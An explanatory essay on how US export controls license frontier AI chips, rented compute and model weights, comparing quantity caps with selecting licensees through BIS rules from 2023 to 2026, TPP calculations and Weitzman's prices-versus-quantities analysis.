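# Allocating licences for frontier AI compute and model access: quantity caps versus chosen licensees

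## What is licensed, and the ways to limit it

Frontier AI models, the most capable systems at a given time, depend on specialised chips that only a handful of companies can design and manufacture. Training such a model takes thousands of these chips running together in a data centre, and serving it to customers takes still more computing power, or "compute". Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the chips to China and some other countries, and an AI developer can withhold its strongest model from the general public. A licence here means any permission granted under such a restriction, whether by a government office to an exporter or by a company to a customer.

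A licensing authority can limit the total compute or model access it releases, choose who receives it, or do both. A good reason for limiting the total may be no reason to prefer one user over another, though people often treat the two decisions as one. Most of the concrete rules come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes export controls. In January 2025 it published the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped chip exports by country, but it later declined to enforce the rule. In January 2026 it opened a narrow route for sales to China. In November 2026 it rescinded the Diffusion Rule and extended its controls to rented computing time.

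### Chips, rented time and models

Chips are the easiest thing to license because they are physical objects that somebody has to ship. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four properties that make compute governable: large clusters are hard to hide, sellers can refuse a given buyer, computing power can be counted, and very few firms carry out the key steps of the supply chain. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to withhold, since anyone who has a copy can make another.

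But a company can train a model on rented chips. A data centre in Malaysia can lawfully buy the hardware and sell time on it to a customer in another country. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, without expressly mentioning rental. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips in the mid-2020s but apparently could rent time on them, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top chip importers. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for large rentals of this kind. BIS also asserted in the preamble that the 2023 wording already covered those in which the Chinese company bought the chips or took more than half of the data centre's compute, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's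 summary.

Rentals are harder to police than sales because a shipment happens once, whereas a data centre can change its customers every month. BIS therefore controls the use of the chips as well as their export. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, as a result, hardware already installed abroad can need a new authorisation when its owner starts serving a different client.

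A licence can also cover a model, giving the licensee either access to it or a copy of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training until the outputs are good. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) treats the weights as the valuable part, because the surrounding code is often public or easier to reconstruct. If customers use an API (an interface for sending requests over a network), the developer runs the model on its own servers and can close their accounts at any time. Customers with a copy of the weights can run or modify the model without the developer, and the copy could be stolen. Sastry and colleagues considered both options for a hypothetical international AI project, and thought that sending weights securely to licensed bodies in each country would be extremely hard. BIS's framework required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed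 models, but BIS removed that control in November 2026.

### Counting compute

American rules measure chips in total processing performance, or TPP. The Compute Law Blog gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations (one multiplication plus one addition) the chip can perform each second. The factor of 2 is there because the multiplication and the addition are counted separately. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip processes, so an operation on 16-bit numbers counts for twice as much as one on 8-bit numbers.

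The Nvidia H100, the data-centre chip most people use as a yardstick, performs about 989 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, with each multiply-accumulate already counted as two operations. Multiplying 989 by the bit length of 16 gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. At 8 bits the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, so its TPP is the same.

The aggregate TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their ratings. The export regulations, in the August 2026 text that CustomsMobile reproduces, call for this total in applications. A TPP limit can therefore restrict either the quantity of chips or the kind of chip. An aggregate limit of 12,000,000 TPP, for example, allows about 760 H100s. A buyer could order a million chips under the per-chip limit that BIS used in January 2026, as long as each was rated below 21,000 TPP.

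TPP also measures only arithmetic, so Nvidia's H200 has the same rating as the H100 despite having more and faster memory. In January 2026, BIS set a limit on memory bandwidth alongside the one on TPP.

### What control over compute is for

Restricting supply is only one of the aims a government might have, which Sastry and colleagues sorted into visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means knowing who holds how much compute and, roughly, what they do with it. A register of chip sales would help even if sellers never turned a buyer away. Allocation means steering compute towards some projects and away from others, or speeding up or slowing down the whole field. Enforcement means stopping or punishing those who break the rules, for instance through hardware that an authority can disable remotely. The paper dates from February 2024, before any of the three BIS rules above, and its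 authors disagreed considerably about which mechanisms were desirable. Sharing out licences is a form of allocation, which they called a blunt tool because it works only if somebody can tell in advance which users will do good and which will do harm.

### Caps, thresholds and ratios

A quantity cap limits the total compute or access that an authority may license, while licensee selection determines which users may hold a licence. An authority can use either without the other. Sastry and colleagues discussed a cap without selection, in the form of a legal limit on the number of AI chips that manufacturers may produce each year. They noted that this quota would give the government no new power to decide who gets the chips, although higher prices might drive some buyers out. Selection alone does not limit the total, because if an authority approves ten buyers, they can order as much as they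 can afford.

One might expect to recognise a cap by the number in it, but BIS has used numbers in at least three ways.

The Diffusion Rule set a true cap for most countries of 790 million TPP each over 2025 to 2027, which Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) estimates is about 50,000 H100s. Each ordinary licence that BIS approved would have counted against that country's cap.

Under the November 2026 rule, a supplier needs a licence for chips bound for a data centre that will provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. A data centre renting 700 H100s to such a company stays below this threshold, at about 11 million TPP. Renting 800 would exceed it, even if the machines were split between two linked sites, because BIS adds linked sites together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*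 (2026), another law firm's note, points out that BIS will review applications above the threshold case by case, so it could in principle license 800 chips or 80,000.

BIS's January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), combines a limit on quantity with a check on the user. It requires an exporter of chips such as the H200 to certify that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the quantity shipped to customers in the United States. If American customers have received 400,000 units, the ceiling for China and Macau is 200,000. The ceiling rises with American sales, and BIS set no absolute figure. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. An exporter that meets the ratio and the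 rule's other conditions is not guaranteed a licence, but it gets a case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial. One of those conditions is that the Chinese buyer screens its own remote customers.

### Standards and lists

An authority that selects users can publish an open standard, which admits every applicant who meets its conditions, or a closed list, which admits only the users named on it. A firm that matches the listed users in every relevant respect still has no right to join the list.

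The November 2026 rule contains something close to both a closed list and an open standard. Shipments to the United Arab Emirates need a licence unless the transaction involves only certain preapproved entities, which form a closed list. For companies that design advanced chips, BIS distinguishes "authorized" designers, who qualify by meeting criteria, from "approved" designers, to whom it has granted that status. Holland & Knight observe that the criteria for authorisation include where the designer has its headquarters, and that Israeli firms, for example, cannot qualify. How open a standard is depends on whether applicants can do anything to meet its conditions. These firms cannot qualify by improving their conduct, so for them the standard is as closed as a list.

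### Rules for dividing a capped total

Suppose the authority has set a cap and the requests add up to more than the cap. It then needs a rule for dividing what there is. The main candidates are these:

- First come, first served. The authority grants applications in order of arrival until nothing remains, and needs to know nothing about the applicants. The Diffusion Rule might have drifted this way in practice: BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* included a running tally of the compute licensed to each country, and a tally with no other rule attached favours whoever gets approval early.
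- Proportion to requests. Every applicant receives the same fraction of what it asked for.
- Past use. Firms that already had access get more of it, or get it sooner. This is a prior-use preference, and lawyers often call it grandfathering.
- Merit. The authority scores the applicants, perhaps on the public benefit of their projects, and works down the ranking. Merit differs from a security standard in that a standard only sorts applicants into pass and fail, and so cannot choose between two who pass.
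- Auction. Licences go to the highest bidders. A cap that binds makes each licence worth more than it would be if licences were plentiful, and an auction lets the seller collect much of that extra value, the scarcity rent.
- Lottery. The authority draws names, which spares it from judging anyone.

Sastry and colleagues illustrated a variant of the proportional rule in which a government-run "compute reserve" buys most new AI chips. When the reserve judges that progress is outrunning society's ability to adapt, it fills half of each order placed in the previous six months and holds back the rest for at least another six. The total released then depends on how much people ordered, whereas under a cap the authority sets the total and the orders determine what fraction is filled.

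### Four firms and 100 units

The following invented example applies these rules to the same facts. An authority will license 100 units of compute. Firms A and B held all of last year's supply, C and D are new, and only A and C meet the security standard. The value column shows what each unit is worth to the firm that uses it, excluding any harm to other people.

| Firm | Used last year | Wants now | Value per unit | Meets security standard | Share in proportion to requests | Value of that share |
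|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 80 | 5 | Yes | 33.3 | 167 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 3 | No | 25.0 | 75 |
| C | 0 | 60 | 8 | Yes | 25.0 | 200 |
| D | 0 | 40 | 6 | No | 16.7 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 240 | | | 100 | 542 |

The four firms request 240 units in total, so the proportional rule gives each firm 100/240 of its request, or just under 42%. This allocation is worth about 542. B and C receive the same number of units because they requested the same number, although C would get nearly three times as much value from each unit.

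The rule also rewards exaggeration. If C claims to need 120 units and the other firms are honest, requests rise to 300 and every firm receives a third of what it asked for. C then gets 40 units instead of the 25 it would have received by being honest. If all four firms double their requests, each gets the same amount as if all had been honest, and the authority cannot tell from the forms how much each firm needs.

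Nearly 42 of the 100 units have gone to B and D, which fail the security standard. The authority can keep compute from both firms by adding selection to the cap and licensing only A and C. But A wants 80 units and C wants 60, so the authority still needs a rule for dividing the 100. If it divides them in proportion to requests, A receives 57.1 units and C receives 42.9, for a total value of about 629. If it serves firms in the order they apply and A is first, A takes 80 and C gets the remaining 20, for a total of 560. If C is first, C takes 60 and A gets 40, for a total of 680.

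Selection alone would settle the division only if the standard were strict enough to bring demand below the cap. If only firm A passed, it would receive its 80 units and the remaining 20 would be unallocated.

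## The case for capping the total quantity

The AI projects that worry people most are those that need the most compute, whether to train a frontier model or to serve one to millions of users. An authority that caps total compute therefore limits how many of these projects can go ahead and how large they can get, even if it knows nothing about the people behind them.

The number of chips a country or buyer can import affects how quickly it could train a frontier model. The AI Diffusion Rule controlled the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, according to Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions on AI Technologies* (2025), a law firm's summary. At 40% of the H100's rated 16-bit speed, 50,000 of the chips, roughly the rule's three-year cap for an ordinary country, would reach 10^26 operations in about 58 days. It would take nearly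 five years with 1,700 chips, roughly what one buyer could import in a year without a licence.

In the rule's preamble, BIS warned that better models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, support cyber attacks and assist mass surveillance. It also expected vetted users to produce large benefits with the same models, so it had reasons to select users as well as to limit the total. But selecting users requires officials to predict what buyers will do, which is difficult because a dishonest buyer can answer every question correctly and an honest one can later change owners. A total is easier to check, because officials can add up the TPP on the licences they have issued and compare it with exporters' sales records.

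A cap also spares officials from judging how trustworthy each buyer is. If they grant applications until the total is reached, they do not have to compare a bank in Kazakhstan with a university in Brazil, and neither applicant gains much by lobbying them about its character.

### When a fixed quantity beats a price

A government could also limit compute by charging a fee and letting anyone willing to pay it buy. Martin Weitzman's "Prices vs. Quantities" (1974) compares the two methods when a regulator must set the cap or fee before it knows how much the regulated activity is worth to the people who engage in it. If it knew that value, the choice would not matter, since for every cap there is a fee that leads to the same total. If it misjudges the value, a cap still fixes the quantity and the price of a licence changes, whereas under a fee the price is fixed and the quantity changes.

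Weitzman's reasoning about the costs and benefits of producing a good also applies to compute. Suppose the first unit is worth 150 to users, and each further unit is worth 1 less than the one before. The first 90 units do no harm, but each unit after that does 5 more harm than the last. The best total is 100 units, where one more would add 50 of value and 50 of harm. The authority can aim for that total with a cap of 100 units or a fee of 50 per unit.

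If demand is stronger than the authority expected, so that every unit is worth 30 more, the best total becomes 105. Under the cap, users still get 100, which is five too few, and society loses about 75. Under the fee, they keep buying until another unit is worth only 50 to them, which happens at 130 units. That is 25 too many, and because harm is rising fast at that point, the loss is about 1,875.

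If every unit instead does the same harm of 50, the fee works better than the cap. Users facing the fee buy 130 units, which is the right number, while the cap of 100 loses 450 of value.

Weitzman's condition compares two slopes. Let *h* be how fast the harm of an extra unit rises as the total grows, *v* how fast the value of an extra unit falls, and σ² the variance of the authority's error about demand. When both slopes are constant, the expected advantage of the cap over the fee is:

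σ² × (h − v) / 2v²

The cap causes the smaller loss if *h* is greater than *v*. Substituting the example's squared error, 900, for σ² gives a difference between the two losses of 900 × (5 − 1) / 2 = 1,800. Uncertainty about harm favours neither method as long as it is unrelated to uncertainty about demand, because an authority that misjudges harm will set both the cap and the fee at the wrong level.

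If harm rises steeply past some level of compute, perhaps because a model that can help design a pathogen becomes trainable there, the authority should fix the quantity rather than the price. We can only guess whether harm rises that steeply, and where. The cap also has to apply to the quantity that causes the harm. If the danger begins when a single cluster passes a certain size, a national total is only a proxy, since a country could put 50,000 H100s in one building or spread them over fifty. Weitzman compares a cap with a price, so his argument gives no reason to prefer a cap to choosing users.

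### The country caps in the Diffusion Rule

The Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen US allies and partners could buy chips almost freely. BIS would presume denial of licences for countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia. Every other country, including Poland, Switzerland, India and Brazil, had a cap on the quantity of chips it could buy.

BIS (2025) would presume approval for applications until a country reached its cap of 790 million TPP, and follow a policy of denial after that. The cap was cumulative for 2025 to 2027 and excluded chips exported earlier. Because BIS counted the chips it had licensed, one that broke in 2026 would apparently still have counted towards the cap. If a government gave the United States formal assurances, BIS could up to double that country's cap, to 1.58 billion TPP, or about 100,000 H100s.

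BIS said it wanted to give industry a predictable three-year plan while limiting the spread of the most advanced models and the largest clusters. It excluded some chips from the count, including those sold to validated end users (buyers it had approved in advance).

It also let each buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP, about 1,700 H100s, per calendar year without a licence. The limit covered deliveries from all exporters combined, and each buyer had to certify that it had not already reached the limit. BIS defined the buyer as the ultimate parent company that owned the chips, so a firm could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. Arnold & Porter note that these small orders did not count towards the country's cap.

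Small orders could add up, though. A company that used its full allowance in all three years would receive 80.7 million TPP. Ten unrelated companies could therefore import 807 million TPP without a licence, slightly more than the entire country cap. In effect, the rule capped what large buyers without prior approval could obtain, rather than the total compute in a country. That fits a concern about big training runs much better than a concern about mass deployment.

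### From publication to rescission

BIS gave exporters until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, but days before the deadline the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance On Advanced Computing* (2025), BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce it and promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement.

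On 8 June 2026, the official online code still contained the rule's worldwide licence requirement (eCFR, *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, 2026). The Commerce Department had drafted a replacement but withdrew it in March, as Tom's Hardware reported in *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. Like the rule, the draft sorted orders by quantity. Orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have gone through quickly. An organisation that wanted 200,000 or more in one country would have had to invest in American AI infrastructure, and its government would have had to negotiate with Washington.

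BIS finally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in the November 2026 document that introduced its controls on rented compute. The document describes the rule as one that "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). There is therefore no record of how the caps would have worked, including who would have used them up first and whether officials would have held to 790 million TPP when a friendly government asked for more.

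### A ceiling tied to American sales

The January 2026 rule on chips for China instead caps exports at 50% of American sales of the same product. BIS measures both quantities in aggregate TPP, and counts American sales from the product's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the licence application. Counting chips would give the same percentage, because both quantities are of the same product.

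Suppose Nvidia has shipped 600,000 H200s to American customers and none to China. The ceiling on exports to China is half the American total, or 300,000. Nvidia exports 250,000, and American customers then buy another 100,000. The ceiling rises to 350,000, so Nvidia can export another 100,000. Under a fixed cap of 300,000, it could have exported only 50,000 more.

Each product has its own ceiling, so sales of AMD's MI325X, a comparable chip, don't count against the H200's. Past American sales also count in full toward a product's ceiling. Nvidia had largely wound down production of the H200's generation before the Chinese orders arrived, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (2026). The H200's ceiling was therefore probably based mostly on what American customers had bought in earlier years.

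BIS said the conditions were partly meant to ensure that China's advanced computing would not exceed American capabilities or supply. A ratio suits that aim, but it would be a poor safeguard if the danger lay in China reaching some absolute level of compute, because the ceiling rises fastest when American data centres are buying most. Weitzman's argument for fixing a quantity therefore gives this rule little support.

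BIS also wanted to protect American buyers. An exporter must certify that it will not fill a Chinese order if doing so would delay any existing or new order from an American customer for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. It must also certify that production for China will not divert foundry capacity (factory time at chipmakers such as TSMC) from similar or better chips for American users. Delays would show up in an order book, but diversion is harder to detect because someone has to work out what the factory would otherwise have made. This became a practical question by March 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company was restarting H200 production to meet Chinese orders.

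The GAIN AI Act, from the Republican senator Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, would have required chip companies to serve American customers before selling overseas. The Senate passed it in October 2025, but negotiators later removed it from the annual defence bill amid White House opposition, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that Nvidia had also opposed it.

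When American demand rises, a priority rule leaves fewer chips for everybody else, while a ratio raises the ceiling for China. Suppose a company can make a million chips and American customers order 800,000. A priority rule leaves 200,000 for everybody else, but only 50,000 if American orders rise to 950,000. With a 50% ratio alone, the same rise would lift China's ceiling from 400,000 to 475,000. BIS requires both the ratio and the supply certifications, so in effect it lets China have whichever amount is smaller.

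The GAIN AI Act had not become law by early December 2026. Banks had by then turned to the AI Overwatch Act, which would replace the earlier bill's priority rule with a ban of at least 18 months on sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act to the next defence bill, which Congress still had to pass.

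### What reached China by late 2026

Chinese authorities gave ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent permission in January 2026 to buy more than 400,000 Nvidia H200 chips between them, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia received its first licence, for a small number, in February. By May the Commerce Department had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips, but Nvidia had delivered none, as Engadget reported in *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. If the 75,000 limit was per company, as later shipments suggest, the approvals covered up to 750,000 chips.

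Several large internet companies received about 10,000 H200s each later in the year, according to Reuters reporting relayed in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. About 600,000 more were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. The chips in Hong Kong amount to about 9.5 billion TPP, twelve times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed Poland over three years.

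Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter ending 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that this figure covers all Hopper chips, including the H200. Divided among 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, far too little for an H200, so Nvidia cannot have booked most of the Hong Kong stock as sales in that quarter.

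On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these products to China, and gave no reason. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused deliveries before then, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The 50% ceiling has therefore had no real test. Beijing's import policy seems to have determined how many chips reached Chinese data centres.

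### Queues, harmless buyers and Chinese chips

A country cap does not determine who gets the chips inside the country. The export regulations, as CustomsMobile reproduces them, required exporters to file a separate application for each capped country. One cloud company's order for 50,000 H100s could have used up a country's allowance until the end of 2027, and BIS would then have refused a national laboratory that applied for 5,000 a week later.

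Defenders of the cap can reply that running a queue takes less judgement than assessing character, and that the small-order exception kept most buyers out of the queue. This is a good answer for a hospital or a university department, but not for the laboratory, whose order is too big for the exception.

The cap also applied to buyers under no suspicion. Ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the exempt allies, but the other 17 faced caps. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and "not a security risk", according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*.

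One argument for capping the total is that officials cannot reliably tell a harmless buyer from a front company, and even an honest buyer may resell its chips or rent them out. But the Biden administration also wanted to keep the industry at home. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argued that the United States should not "offshore" the technology. A harmless data centre in Portugal would undermine that aim as much as a suspicious one. To the extent that the cap served this aim, the dangers of AI are a weaker justification for the burden it placed on Portugal.

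Another complaint is that a cap fixed in TPP shrinks each year relative to the frontier. If the world's largest cluster doubles in size annually, a cap equal to half of it in 2025 equals an eighth of it in 2027. The withdrawn 2026 draft suggests how quickly officials' sense of scale was changing. The Diffusion Rule had allowed a whole country about 50,000 H100s, while the draft's top category, for a single organisation in one country, began at 200,000 chips, each much faster than an H100.

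BIS had planned to review the allowances for later years annually, which would have met part of this complaint. Some supporters of the cap would not want it met, because they want the capped countries to fall behind. A fixed cap shrinks relative to the frontier, but it allows more capability in absolute terms over time, because developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less compute. The same 790 million TPP therefore becomes a stricter limit if a government's aim is to keep its lead, and a looser one if its aim is to prevent a model that could help somebody build a weapon.

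The chip companies' main objection was that capped buyers would turn to China. ABC News reported that Nvidia and AMD made this argument. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate that the rule had signalled to 120 nations that they could not necessarily count on American supply. Oracle, which rents out computing capacity, warned in January 2025 that the rule would hand much of the world market to Chinese competitors. All of these companies stood to lose sales. Other AI companies publicly supported the rule, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025).

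In the short run, the objection depends on whether Chinese chipmakers have chips to spare. Three Chinese companies lined up to buy more than 400,000 H200s in January 2026, which suggests that domestic production was not meeting demand even at home. The United States can also make Chinese chips riskier to use abroad. According to Wiley Rein, BIS warned in May 2025, the same week it abandoned the Diffusion Rule, that anyone using Huawei's Ascend AI chips might be violating American export controls, because Huawei had probably broken those controls to develop or produce them.

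The objection has more force over a longer period, because capped countries would be a ready market for any Chinese company that expanded production. But China's case shows that generous supply does not always prevent a switch. When the United States opened a route for H200 sales to China, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, argued that the sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Beijing then held up the imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. Most of the capped countries have no comparable chip industry to protect, so whether they bought from Nvidia or Huawei would depend much more on what the United States allowed them to buy.

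## The case for licensing users who meet a published standard

A thousand H100s are less dangerous in a guarded data centre that checks its customers than in a front company's warehouse. If the danger depends on who holds the chips and how well they guard them, an authority can publish the conditions that make a holder safe and license everyone who meets them. It then has no reason to limit the total or to prefer some qualified applicants to others.

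In the earlier example of four firms, only A and C met the security standard, and under the cap of 100 units they could produce at most 680 of value. Without the cap, A gets the 80 units it wants and C gets 60, for a total value of 880. D could add another 240 by improving its security enough to pass. These figures exclude harm to other people, so the argument depends on the standard being good enough that firms that pass do little harm with any amount of compute.

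A published standard also helps companies plan, because they can work out whether they will qualify before spending a billion dollars on a building. Under a country cap, a company would also have to guess how many others would apply before it did.

BIS made part of this argument in the preamble to the Diffusion Rule, where it said that security conditions could address the risk in places where chips might be diverted or misused. But it conceded that some risk of theft or diversion remains even when a validated user is in an allied country with good export controls.

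### What a standard can test

The simplest condition is where a company has its headquarters. BIS's October 2023 rule also applies this condition to a buyer's ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai group fails. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that BIS wanted to prevent Chinese firms from buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and branches.

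Other conditions concern conduct. Until November 2026 a data centre could apply to become a validated end user and so receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile required a credible plan for, or a track record of, meeting physical, cyber and personnel security standards and respecting human rights. The data centre also had to comply with American export law, and the company, its parents and its subsidiaries had to be free of ties to military or military-intelligence users. A new company could qualify because BIS would accept a plan in place of a record, but somebody had to judge whether the plan was credible.

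A standard can also cover the applicant's customers, as the January 2026 conditions for H200 sales to China do. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) also requires an independent tester in the United States to verify the performance of these chips, so it does not have to rely on the seller's performance claims.

A data centre's customers can change after an inspection, so a standard that covers them needs to require regular reports or permission for changes.

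### The two validated end-user routes

Validated End User status for data centres dates from October 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) states the aim of cultivating "trusted ecosystems" for the use of advanced chips. Three months later, the Diffusion Rule split the status in two, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes.

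Universal status was for companies from the United States and certain allied and partner countries. A single authorisation would let the holder build data centres anywhere except in arms-embargoed countries. The holder had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and those allied and partner countries, and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside that group.

Suppose a universal holder owned a million H100s. At least 750,000 would have to stay in the United States and allied countries. The holder could put the other 250,000 elsewhere, with up to 70,000 in Brazil, for example. Brazil's cap for all ordinary licences over three years was only about 50,000. To put another 25,000 chips outside the allied group, the holder would first have to add 75,000 inside it.

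Companies headquartered anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries could apply for National status, which covered data centres in specified locations up to a specified scale. The White House's summary of the rule put the limit at the equivalent of 320,000 advanced GPUs over two years, more than six times an ordinary country's three-year cap.

Both routes therefore selected companies and limited quantity. Each holder of national status had a fixed cap, while universal status had ratios that let a company expand abroad as it expanded at home. The country caps also gave companies a reason to seek validation, since chips that validated users bought did not count against those caps. BIS said it expected the caps to encourage companies to meet the security conditions.

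A supporter of a pure standard would ask why a company that has met every security condition should be limited to 320,000 chips. BIS also wanted to keep American companies ahead and the largest clusters in low-risk countries, and a company's good security does nothing to preserve the American lead.

The Diffusion Rule's treatment of allies was closer to a pure standard. A company located and headquartered in one of the 18 allied countries could buy chips without a licence or a numerical limit if it signed a certificate. In the certificate, the company promised not to pass the chips to companies from outside the group, or rent them to such companies for training models above the rule's threshold of 10^26 operations.

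BIS abolished validated status for data centres in November 2026, along with the rest of this framework. The older general validated end-user programme, which covers other goods, remains in place, according to National Law Review.

### The November 2026 rule

The interim final rule that replaced the Diffusion Rule took effect on 19 November 2026; BIS collects comments on such rules after they take effect. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes BIS as saying it wants to undermine the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. The rule addresses three ways that National Law Review says a Chinese company could get around the earlier controls: renting chips abroad, diverting them through a third country, or designing its own and having a foreign foundry make them.

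For rentals, BIS uses the threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP described earlier. It covers rentals to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, if the supplier knows about them. National Law Review calculates that 758 of Nvidia's H100s, or 334 of its newer B200s, would pass the threshold. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low and points out that the Diffusion Rule let a buyer import more than twice as much without a licence. At 40% of their rated speed, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations.

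BIS adds up the computing power that all restricted companies receive at a data centre. If four Chinese start-ups each rent 200 H100s from the same operator, the total is about 12.7 million TPP, which is over the licensing threshold, although each start-up alone is far below it. Three such start-ups would not have needed a licence, so whether the operator can take another without one depends partly on which restricted customers it already has.

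A data centre below the threshold can still need a licence. For example, a data centre with 1,000 H100s might rent 700 to one Chinese company. Those chips total only 11 million TPP, but they are 70% of the data centre's compute, above the 50% limit in BIS's reading of its 2023 rule. If the same 700 chips were in a data centre with 10,000, neither control would apply.

Suppliers must also find out who the data centre's customers are. BIS expects them to obtain the results of the data centre's own checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a restricted use, unless it resolves the doubt before shipping. Holland & Knight note that the control also covers customers from unrestricted countries who train models for a Chinese company.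 If the use of chips already installed abroad changes to a restricted one, whoever holds them needs the new authorisation, even if they had no part in the original sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

BIS exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, if the exporter reports the arrangement. According to WilmerHale, the exemption excludes any system designed or used to generate new content. A Chinese retailer could therefore rent 5,000 H100s in Thailand to suggest shoes to its customers, but would lose the exemption if it also used them to write advertisements.

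To prevent diversion, BIS requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the quantity or use. Recipients are exempt if they or their ultimate parents are headquartered in the United States. According to National Law Review, suppliers to exempt recipients must send BIS monthly reports identifying the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the product, its TPP and the quantity. The exemption covers only this country requirement, so an American cloud company can import chips into Malaysia without a licence but would still need one to rent more than 12 million TPP of them to Chinese companies.

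In the United Arab Emirates, buyers outside the list of preapproved entities need a licence, but BIS presumes it will approve their applications, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Neither this presumption nor a place on the list overrides the data-centre control.

Chip designers face a separate test because a foundry may not know what a customer's design is for. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) and the rules that followed require foundries to presume that certain advanced chips are for data centres, and therefore controlled, unless the foundries can show otherwise. The November rule removes some ways of showing this. It also requires foundries and packaging companies to have a licence to transfer advanced data-centre chips anywhere in the world if the designer is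 neither "approved" nor "authorized".

To be authorized, a designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country that belongs to one of two groups defined by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS (2026) extended the deadline to apply for approved status to 31 December 2026. After that date, applicants may count as authorized for 180 days.

The rule has no quantity cap. Its main elements can be sorted as follows.

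| Element | Effect | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million TPP for restricted companies | Licence needed above this amount | Threshold |
| Five countries | Licence needed for any quantity | Country-wide requirement, with no minimum quantity |
| Recipients with US headquarters in those countries | No country licence if suppliers report monthly | Open standard, but only for American groups |
| Preapproved entities in the UAE | No country licence | Closed list |
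| Authorized chip designers | Foundry avoids the designer-based licence | Open standard, limited by headquarters |
| Approved chip designers | Foundry avoids the designer-based licence | Closed list that companies can apply to join |
| Recommender systems | Outside the data-centre threshold if reported | Open standard based on use |

Most of the published conditions determine who needs a licence. If a company needs one, BIS has promised only to review its application case by case, except in the UAE. For validated end-user status, by contrast, the conditions described what an applicant had to do to be approved.

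### Headquarters as a proxy for risk

The location of a company's headquarters is weak evidence of how well it guards its chips. An Israeli chip designer cannot become authorized even if its security is excellent, while a careless designer in a qualifying country still passes the headquarters test. In Malaysia, a local hospital group needs a licence to import a few dozen chips, but an American cloud company can import thousands without one.

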